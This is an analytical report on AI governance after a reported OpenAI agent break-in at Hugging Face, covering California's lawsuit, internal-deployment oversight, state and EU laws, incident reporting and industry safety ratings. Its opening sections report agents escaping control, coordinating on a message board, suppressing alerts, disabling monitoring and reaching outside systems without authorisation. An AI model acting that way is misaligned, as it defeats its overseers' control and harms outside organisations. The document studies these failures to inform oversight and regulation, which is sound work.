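On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that it created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has already admitted that it switched off safeguards and should have responded faster to some early signals. It has not conceded that it knowingly endangered the public or that the attack was, in Bonta's words, "entirely foreseeable".

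Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This may be the most important claim for judging the company's review process, but the complaint's introduction doesn't identify a policy that staff broke.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". How alarming the number is depends on what OpenAI counted, because an agent opening a forbidden web page and a group of agents breaking into another company might each count as one loss of control.

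OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards. The problem may well be common to the industry, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the case forces OpenAI to hand over more, its internal messages could show who approved the tests and who knew about the message board in May.

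Monitoring may also need more protection than OpenAI first gave it, because a rule that every test must have a monitor helps much less if the agents being tested can turn the monitor off. Boone reports that Bonta noted OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Why a release trigger can miss internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report, published by Apollo Research in April 2025, more than a year before the break-in, warned that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and would perhaps keep some of them internal for as long as they were in service.

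A review that starts before a release may then come very late or never happen. The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the public one, and access to code, computing power and security systems that no customer would get. Companies also have a strong reason to use it for important work, such as research on the next generation of models. A flaw in the model could therefore affect its successors before any outsider had seen it.

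The break-in also shows that a model used only inside a company can harm outsiders. OpenAI had not released the model, but the break-in harmed another company.

Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, although they acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about it. That was an overstatement for OpenAI, because the Preparedness Framework published the same month covers some internal use. The newer Frontier Governance Framework does too.

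These rules leave it unclear whether a prototype under test counts as being in use. On one reading, the prototype was a powerful agent working on OpenAI's systems, so the framework applied before the tests began. On a narrower reading, staff were only measuring it, and the framework would apply once they had the results. The narrower reading is natural for an ordinary benchmark, in which a model only answers questions, but it makes little sense for thousands of agents that can write and run code for days.

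Google's rule on internal use has a similar problem, because it covers loss of control but not misuse such as cyberattacks. A case like this one involves both, so whether it needs a governance decision could depend on how staff label it. Laws can have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some research and testing before a system enters service.

### A team and a board for internal deployment

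Apollo proposes making the start of internal use a separate trigger for testing. Companies would test a highly advanced system before their own staff began to use it, looking especially for scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies would then write policies on who could use the system, for what purposes and under what conditions.

Two new bodies would run this process. An Internal Deployment Team would do the technical work, including monitoring, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about internal use. The board would also share a system card with authorised employees and selected government agencies before internal use began, and it could receive whistleblower reports. The report compares this with the rules for dangerous biological agents and new chemicals, which apply to laboratory work long before there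 is a product to sell.

The proposal could slow researchers down a great deal, since they constantly change models and start new runs and would have to wait for a board's approval. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in. No board could consider each one, so it would have to approve whole classes of work and rely on staff to notice when a run no longer fitted its class. Its members would need technical knowledge and access to the company's most valuable secrets, which would make them hard to find and increase the risk of leaks. A board of the company's own executives would be easier to set up, but it might approve whatever they already wanted to do.

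Stix and colleagues reduce some of these drawbacks by limiting the proposal to highly advanced systems with broad abilities. They also want to give the public only high-level information, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but the public would have to rely on the board and the government to notice a problem.

Working without such controls can also lead to expense and delay. OpenAI says that its repairs took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. The company also paused other training and stopped all use of the prototype. A permanent team would have to delay work a great deal to be as disruptive.

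The board alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. If it had met in June, it might well have approved a routine test in an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. The team would have been more useful if it had been told about the May sighting and could have stopped a run without first persuading the people who wanted the results. OpenAI's new rules on monitoring and decision rights give existing staff some of these duties but do not create an independent board.

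### Models that may never be released

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing that their companies should not release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described this debate. Many employees reportedly doubted that the companies could safely release these models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

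The sources are anonymous, and readers can't tell from their number how common these views are. But the companies did not dismiss the problem in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

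Anthropic's point is especially important if review depends on release. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it could also postpone the launch reviews indefinitely while employees keep using the model for valuable work. A company would find it hard to stop using such a model.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model only partly solves this problem. The 30 days start only once the company finds the increased risk, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days.

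Mills also describes an intermediate option, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access to products for business, science and mathematics. Responsible-AI reviewers would then examine each product before launch. Frontier reviewers might have no launch of their own to prepare for unless the company also treated the model behind those products as released.

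## How laws divide the same hazards

Legislators have divided AI hazards much as the companies have. California regulates catastrophic risks from the most capable models under one law and companion chatbots under another. A company could comply with both laws even if the employees responsible for each did not coordinate.

### California's two laws and New York's version

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, followed the governor's 2024 veto of a broader bill. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch", because it relies mainly on making companies disclose what they do.

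The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists three kinds:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
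- committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This second condition excludes a lot of harm, no matter how many people are hurt. Suppose a bad update to a companion chatbot led 60 teenagers to seriously injure themselves in one night, and a court treated this as a single incident. There would be enough injuries, but the chatbot would probably not meet any of the three descriptions if it had only talked to its users as its makers trained it to.

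New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can largely reuse its California paperwork. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

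Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. New York requires them to send the new office a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

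California's SB 243 regulates how companies operate companion chatbots and doesn't address the abilities of the underlying models. ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces its text. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. The operator can't let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring people in crisis to a helpline, and it must publish details of that protocol.

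Users the operator knows are minors get more protection. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the operator must always tell them they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, the operator must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

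At most companies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would naturally fall to the frontier-risk team, which already tests for most of the dangers they cover. SB 243 would fall mainly to trust and safety, which handles crisis protocols and identifies underage users, while product engineers would build the reminders the law requires. The two teams would also face legal action from different parties. Individuals can sue under SB 243 for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue and leaves enforcement to New York's attorney general.

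### Incidents that companies need not report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. In a commentary written soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the definition covers it. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth applies when all of the following are true:

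- a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- this did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour;
- the incident shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Evidence published since they wrote leaves the first in doubt too. The agents were often open about acting outside their task, although their message board looks like evasion. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which is closer to what the fourth category describes.

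The definition is also somewhat circular, because a company must decide that an incident shows greater risk before it has to report the facts that would let anyone else judge. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody was hurt. They also want laws to depend less on deployment and to give governments more information about unreleased models. Companies would file many more reports, some of them trivial, but the extra work should be modest because existing reports are short. New York requires little more than the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

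### The EU's code: four fixed risks and an open list

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and all four companies have signed it.

Under the safety and security chapter, a provider first writes a framework for managing these risks. It then identifies the risks a model could pose, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses them again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

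Providers must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a wider list that covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The frontier process therefore overlaps with responsible-AI review. A specialist in pathogens is poorly placed to judge whether a model threatens people's rights, so a frontier team that took the list seriously would need help from colleagues who make such judgements about products. But a team could instead write only a short explanation of why none of the wider risks was systemic.

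A risk that a company accepts as systemic can block a launch, because the chapter lets signatories continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signatories must also assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If OpenAI put emotional dependence on its list of systemic risks, for example, it would have to make somebody responsible for it. That would close the simplest kind of gap, where nobody is assigned to look for a risk.

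A company could still put the hazard outside the chapter by attributing it to the product. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models, not AI systems, and a companion's voice and memory belong to the system around the model. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to consider the foreseeable context in which a model will operate, including other software. It is unclear how far that obliges a frontier team to study a particular app.

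### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulates services. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment can cover an interface that encourages addictive use.

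This work belongs mostly to trust and safety, though much of it resembles responsible-AI review. The Act also directly affects company structure, because a very large service must have a compliance function independent of its operations. The service must also pay for an independent audit each year.

Grok is the clearest example of a chatbot that the Act covers, because it operates inside X. The Commission's inquiry into whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok depends on that connection. A stand-alone chatbot has the same duties as X only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. A private companion app with no search engine and no public posts might fall outside these duties even if it became just as popular.

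### Teenage dependence under each law

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to the hypothetical voice companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening. After a year she has stopped seeing her friends and is miserable whenever the app is down. She has never mentioned suicide. The company knows her age, and it has many thousands of users like her.

| Law | Team most likely to handle it | Duties that apply to her dependence |
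|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier risk | None, because it is not a catastrophic risk |
| SB 243 | Trust and safety, with product engineers | Tell her the companion is an AI; warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors; remind her to take a break every three hours |
| EU code of practice | Frontier risk, with help from responsible-AI reviewers | Consider whether dependence is a systemic risk; if so, assess it, reduce it to an acceptable level and assign responsibility for it |
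| Digital Services Act | Trust and safety, with the compliance function | Assess and reduce harm to minors' wellbeing, but only if the companion is part of a designated service |

SB 243 is the only one of these laws that clearly protects her in practice, but the protection is limited. If each evening counts as a separate conversation, she could spend more than 1,000 hours with the companion in a year without ever reaching the three-hour mark that triggers a reminder. The reminder would also give her information she already has. SB 243 does not require the operator to measure dependence or change a product that causes it. Her family could sue if the company broke one of the law's specific duties, but not simply because the companion made her dependent.

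The result under the EU code depends on the company's own judgement. Her case fits better under public health than under harmful manipulation, because nobody is strategically trying to change her beliefs or behaviour. One teenager's unhappiness is not a systemic risk, but if a company's own estimates showed heightened attachment among very large numbers of teenagers, it would have trouble explaining why it had not at least considered whether that was one. OpenAI's estimates showed heightened attachment among very large numbers of ChatGPT users in general.

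The Digital Services Act fits her situation best, since it covers minors, mental wellbeing and addictive design, but it applies to the fewest chatbots. A companion built into a large social network would need a yearly risk assessment, while the same companion sold as a separate app might not.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Before August, companies could decline its requests for information. Since 10 August, the Commission has also had detailed rules for getting access to a model, appointing independent experts and running proceedings that could lead to a fine (summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). About 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office worked on AI safety,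 according to Agence Europe, so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the break-in by its agents and Anthropic over a similar incident from the summer, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates the first requests to August and says more than 30 providers received them, so the October requests may have been a second round.

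Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring use is normally a trust-and-safety job, so at least two internal teams would have to contribute to the answers. Nothing in her public description suggests the Commission asked about users' wellbeing or fundamental rights. That focus is understandable after a summer of break-ins, but it gives companies little reason to spend more time on the wider list of risks.

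By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether research is exempt

The AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, so any case over the July break-in may depend on the Act's exemptions for research. Lawyers who think the tests fall outside the Act can rely on three main passages. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts anything a company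 develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research and co-wrote its report on internal deployment, reads the last of these narrowly, taking the word "sole" to exclude a model that also does other work. The Act's preamble also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which loses its exemption once the system goes into service. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, under which scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, OpenAI would find it hard to call tests small and controlled when they involved more than a thousand agents, some of which reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that it had believed the environment was isolated.

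Pistillo also argues that a company puts a system into service when it starts using the system itself in the EU, and that a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. The European Commission takes a similar view in its *General FAQ* of models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act.

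This argument works well for a model that employees use every day to write code. It is weaker for the July tests, because even Pistillo thinks that testing *before* internal deployment probably falls outside the Act. The dispute then depends on whether a prototype under test is already in use. It is also unclear whether any of this took place in the EU, which may be partly why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based there.

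The Commission may have a better argument based on a model's lifecycle. According to PPC Land, its guidelines start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run and treat the provider's later development work as part of the same model. Providers of models that the Act covers must manage systemic risk throughout that lifecycle, including before release. If OpenAI's prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model it sells in the EU, the tests could count as part of that model's development. The argument would fail if the prototype came from a separate run and OpenAI never intended to sell it. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could reject the lifecycle argument altogether.

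Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident in any case. If a model with no connection to any product carried out a similar break-in, regulators might learn of it only if the company chose to tell them.

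Under the broad reading of the exemption, the Act would cover an ordinary model on sale but not a stronger one that a company used only internally. SB 53 avoids this inconsistency by explicitly mentioning internal use. The EU could do the same, though it would have to leave room for harmless experiments, which far outnumber the dangerous ones.

### Integration, or more paperwork

The most visible effect of these laws has been more documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a compliance framework in addition to their own policy on severe risks, while Microsoft revised its existing policy. Keeping two documents may make sense because a voluntary policy can go further than the law or change faster, but employees then have to work with two lists of dangers and two definitions of severe harm.

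The laws do not require this duplication. METR (2025) published a template for a single framework that would satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code. It covers models that a company develops, sells or uses, and includes the four fixed risks and a process for finding others. A company that adopted it would have less paperwork and fewer contradictions. But the company would mostly be combining two frontier laws, and the team that handles SB 243 could still work separately.

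One practical advantage of separate laws is that California could require a suicide protocol for chatbots without first deciding whether suicide belongs in a framework about catastrophes. A single law covering everything from loneliness to bioweapons would probably have taken longer to pass, and the more dramatic dangers might have received most of the attention.

On balance, the American laws reinforce the existing division, because each gives one team a list of duties it can fulfil alone. The EU code could do more to join the reviews, but only if regulators enforce its open-ended part. For example, the Commission could ask a company why it had decided that teenagers' dependence on its chatbot was not a systemic risk. To answer, the frontier team would need usage data from trust and safety and an assessment of psychological harm from the responsible-AI reviewers.

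## What interviews, research maps and outside ratings show

Laws and company documents don't show how well review teams share what they know from day to day. Outsiders have looked for evidence by interviewing people who do the work, which gets closest to daily practice, and by mapping who collaborates with whom in AI safety and AI ethics research and grading companies.

### 161 studies of responsible-AI work

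Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included studies that collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry and excluded papers that only presented a new tool.

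Interviews were by far the most common method, with 106 papers using them. Those papers averaged 27 interviewees each, or roughly 2,900 people in all if nobody took part twice. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three papers studied people in their workplaces, and two used controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what practitioners told researchers about their jobs. Few of those practitioners worked outside the West, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

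Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that qualified for inclusion. They are therefore not complete outsiders, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

### Ownership, incentives, timing and authority

Responsible-AI work has become much more of a profession. In studies from before about 2022, it often depended on one motivated person, and some fairness checks began as "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated roles, written policies and routine tests. But practitioners still described severely understaffed teams, insecure jobs and uncertainty about who was responsible for documentation. Senior managers often gave new positions to product development rather than to responsible-AI teams.

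Deng and colleagues say the lack of organisational support is perhaps the most salient problem. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often met resistance from leaders when a review would cost money or delay a launch. They had more success when they could point to a customer who wanted the work done or a law that required it. Laws like California's may therefore strengthen reviewers' position inside a company before any regulator acts.

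A legal duty can also produce paperwork without much change. The review cites legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that companies set up compliance procedures that could become detached from real reform. Several practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their own reviews into box-ticking.

Reviewers often work to deadlines set by the people building the model or product, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Companies also tend to consult users after they have settled the main features. By then, a reviewer who thinks a companion app should not remember its users is asking colleagues to discard finished work.

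There is less evidence about authority. Some companies have set up algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, but these boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Trust-and-safety staff similarly told Shulruff and Menking that they felt responsible for a product they had little say over.

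Practitioners have made similar complaints since 2019 in studies with different methods and participants, so the problems they describe are probably common rather than limited to a few bad employers. But the count of 120 papers does not show that three quarters of companies neglect this work, because researchers usually ask practitioners about difficulties, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk.

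### Evidence of information passing between teams

The review contains some direct evidence of handovers. In several recent studies, responsible-AI practitioners worked with customer service and trust-and-safety teams to include user-reported incidents in formal audits. Some built internal databases of failures so other teams could see how a system behaved after release. OpenAI could have used a similar arrangement in March 2025, when users were writing to Altman about how well ChatGPT understood them. The studies show that companies can set up such handovers, but not how many have done so or how often the handovers change a product.

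Other studies describe information not reaching the people who need it. Developers of a general-purpose model may have no access to data on how people use the products built on it, while the product developers may know little about how the model was designed. Either group could miss a hazard that arises from combining the model with the product. This can happen between companies, and Deng and colleagues report similar problems between teams within one organisation.

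Even when a finding reaches another team, that team may not understand it. Engineers often struggle to explain the results of a fairness audit to designers, managers and compliance staff. People trained in ethics, law or design have trouble turning principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Requiring teams to pass on findings would therefore work better if they also had to explain what the recipients should do with them.

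Practitioners who work on chatbots complained that existing tools made it hard to assess emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, because developers had designed many of them for systems that sort cases into categories. They wanted tests of whole conversations. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, that its standard launch tests now include simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user adapts to the model's answers, which can expose problems that a fixed script would miss.

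### Missing interviews with frontier-safety staff

This kind of evidence can be narrow, as two of the original studies show. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 in 2023, and they felt that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Researchers in this field rarely re-interview the same people, and doing so makes it less likely that the change came from a difference between two samples. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners with experience of making AI decisions explainable, and found that they improvised methods because their organisations had no set process.

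As Deng and colleagues describe them, neither study focused on staff who test frontier models, and Shulruff and Menking's interviewees worked in trust and safety. So none of the three studies shows how frontier testers decide what to pass on, or whether product reviewers would know whom to ask. Most of the 161 papers are about older kinds of machine learning, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study.

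The closest substitutes come from outside academic research. The New York Times account of ChatGPT and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in both contain more detail about a single company than a typical interview study does. But each began with something that had gone wrong, so neither can show how the same employees handle an ordinary launch.

### Two maps of AI safety and AI ethics research

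Researchers who work on the dangers of very capable AI often call their field AI safety, while those who study bias, accountability and present-day harms often call theirs AI ethics. These fields resemble frontier-risk review and responsible-AI review, respectively. If the two groups rarely work together, the split inside companies might have an intellectual cause as well as an administrative one.

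Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they collaborate. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They gave each paper a score:

safety score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

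Papers scored from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), and only 9.5% were mixed, with a score in between. The researchers scored authors the same way, by combining the keywords from all their papers. After leaving out people with only one paper, they had a network of 4,564 authors.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations in this network joined two authors from the same field. For safety authors the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but the arithmetic works if each cross-field collaboration counts once in the total and once for each field. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

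(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The match suggests that the calculation leaves out authors with keywords from both fields, who made up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%. The 83.1% therefore does not describe the whole network. The specialists did tend to collaborate within their own field, since only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field if they had chosen partners at random. A single stray keyword is enough to place an author in both fields, so the 51% probably overstates how many people seriously work in both.

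The existing links between the fields depend on few people. According to Roytburg and Miller, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of those links. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it addressed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

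| Group | Typical relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not discuss it in substance | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledges it but pursues a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Maps disagreements and looks for shared work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit it | 32 |

The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. A paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention the other field. The small number of hostile papers is more informative, since it suggests that the public quarrel between the two camps takes up very little of their research.

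The study also found that both fields work on some of the same problems, especially transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers more often dealt with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers tried to anticipate what more capable models might do. In much the same way, trust and safety teams deal more with harms that have already happened, while frontier-risk reviewers try to anticipate future ones.

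### Why separate researchers do not prove separate reviews

Neither map includes a company's launch process. A frontier tester can send a worrying result to a product reviewer even if the two have never written a paper together. A manager can require the tester to send it, while nobody has that authority over researchers at different universities.

A co-authorship map can also overstate integration. The joint work of Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind would appear on such a map as integration, even though Google's published procedure leaves a gap between frontier testers and product reviewers.

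Much of the relevant work also never appears at a conference. Companies keep most launch reviews confidential, and a lot of new AI safety research first appears in preprints, which Roytburg and Miller excluded. Their map therefore probably underrepresents the companies that run frontier reviews.

The maps may still help explain a split that other evidence has established. If a company hires frontier testers from one community and responsible-AI reviewers from the other, its teams may use different terms and trust different kinds of evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that strictly dividing the work, with one group handling fairness and the other alignment, can let problems that involve both go unnoticed. They acknowledge that they did not do the fieldwork needed to study institutions and incentives.

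### Scores for the frontier frameworks

Ratings cover companies directly, although mostly through what they publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each framework between 0% and 100% on every criterion, with lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm promises. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

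| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |

The median was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest score. A framework that combined the best answer on each criterion from all twelve companies would have scored 54%. Scores were low partly because the companies were compared with industries that have had decades to develop their rules. A score of 54% is a fairer target than 100%, because each practice behind it is already written down by at least one company.

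These scores are already out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the February 2026 rewrite that weakened its conditions for pausing. Google and Microsoft have also revised their frameworks since, and Microsoft's low mark for identifying risks came before the company added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework.

SaferAI also scored only the frameworks, leaving out system cards, other policies and conduct. A company could therefore score badly because it says little about the good procedures it has, or score well on promises that it later breaks. In 2026, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic said it had substantially implemented its own, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. Yet OpenAI's framework had scored 13 percentage points higher than Google's. Nobody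 has independently checked these answers, but they are a good reason not to read SaferAI's ranking as a ranking of how safe the companies are.

### Grades for present harms and for frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader. It rates nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 37 indicators in six areas, among them present harms and safety frameworks. Seven experts read the evidence, which included survey answers from five of the companies, and gave letter grades in their areas of expertise. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and gave the six areas equal weight in the overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01).

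If companies managed all their risks through one integrated system, their grades for present harms and for frontier frameworks might rise and fall together. The summer and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* provide earlier grades for comparison.

| Company | Area | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Present harms | B− | C+ | B− |
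| Anthropic | Frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Present harms | B | C− | C |
| OpenAI | Frameworks | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Present harms | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Frameworks | D+ | C+ | C |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received higher grades for frameworks and lower grades for present harms. Over the next seven months, both of Anthropic's grades rose, OpenAI's rose only for present harms, and Google DeepMind's fell only for frameworks. The two grades had no steady relationship, at least over this short period.

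Across companies, though, those with better framework grades also tended to have better grades for present harms in July 2026. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the correlation across the nine companies was about 0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It was about 0.84 in July 2025 and 0.48 in December 2025. With so few companies, one or two can change the figure a lot. In 2026, for instance, Meta did better on frameworks than on present harms, while Alibaba Cloud did better on present harms.

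Even a strong correlation would not prove that one kind of review helps the other. A company with plenty of money and public attention can do both separately. Reviewers who think well of a company may rate it generously in more than one area. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to present harms in 2026, on major incidents and military use, so some of the change in scores in that area may come from the change in method.

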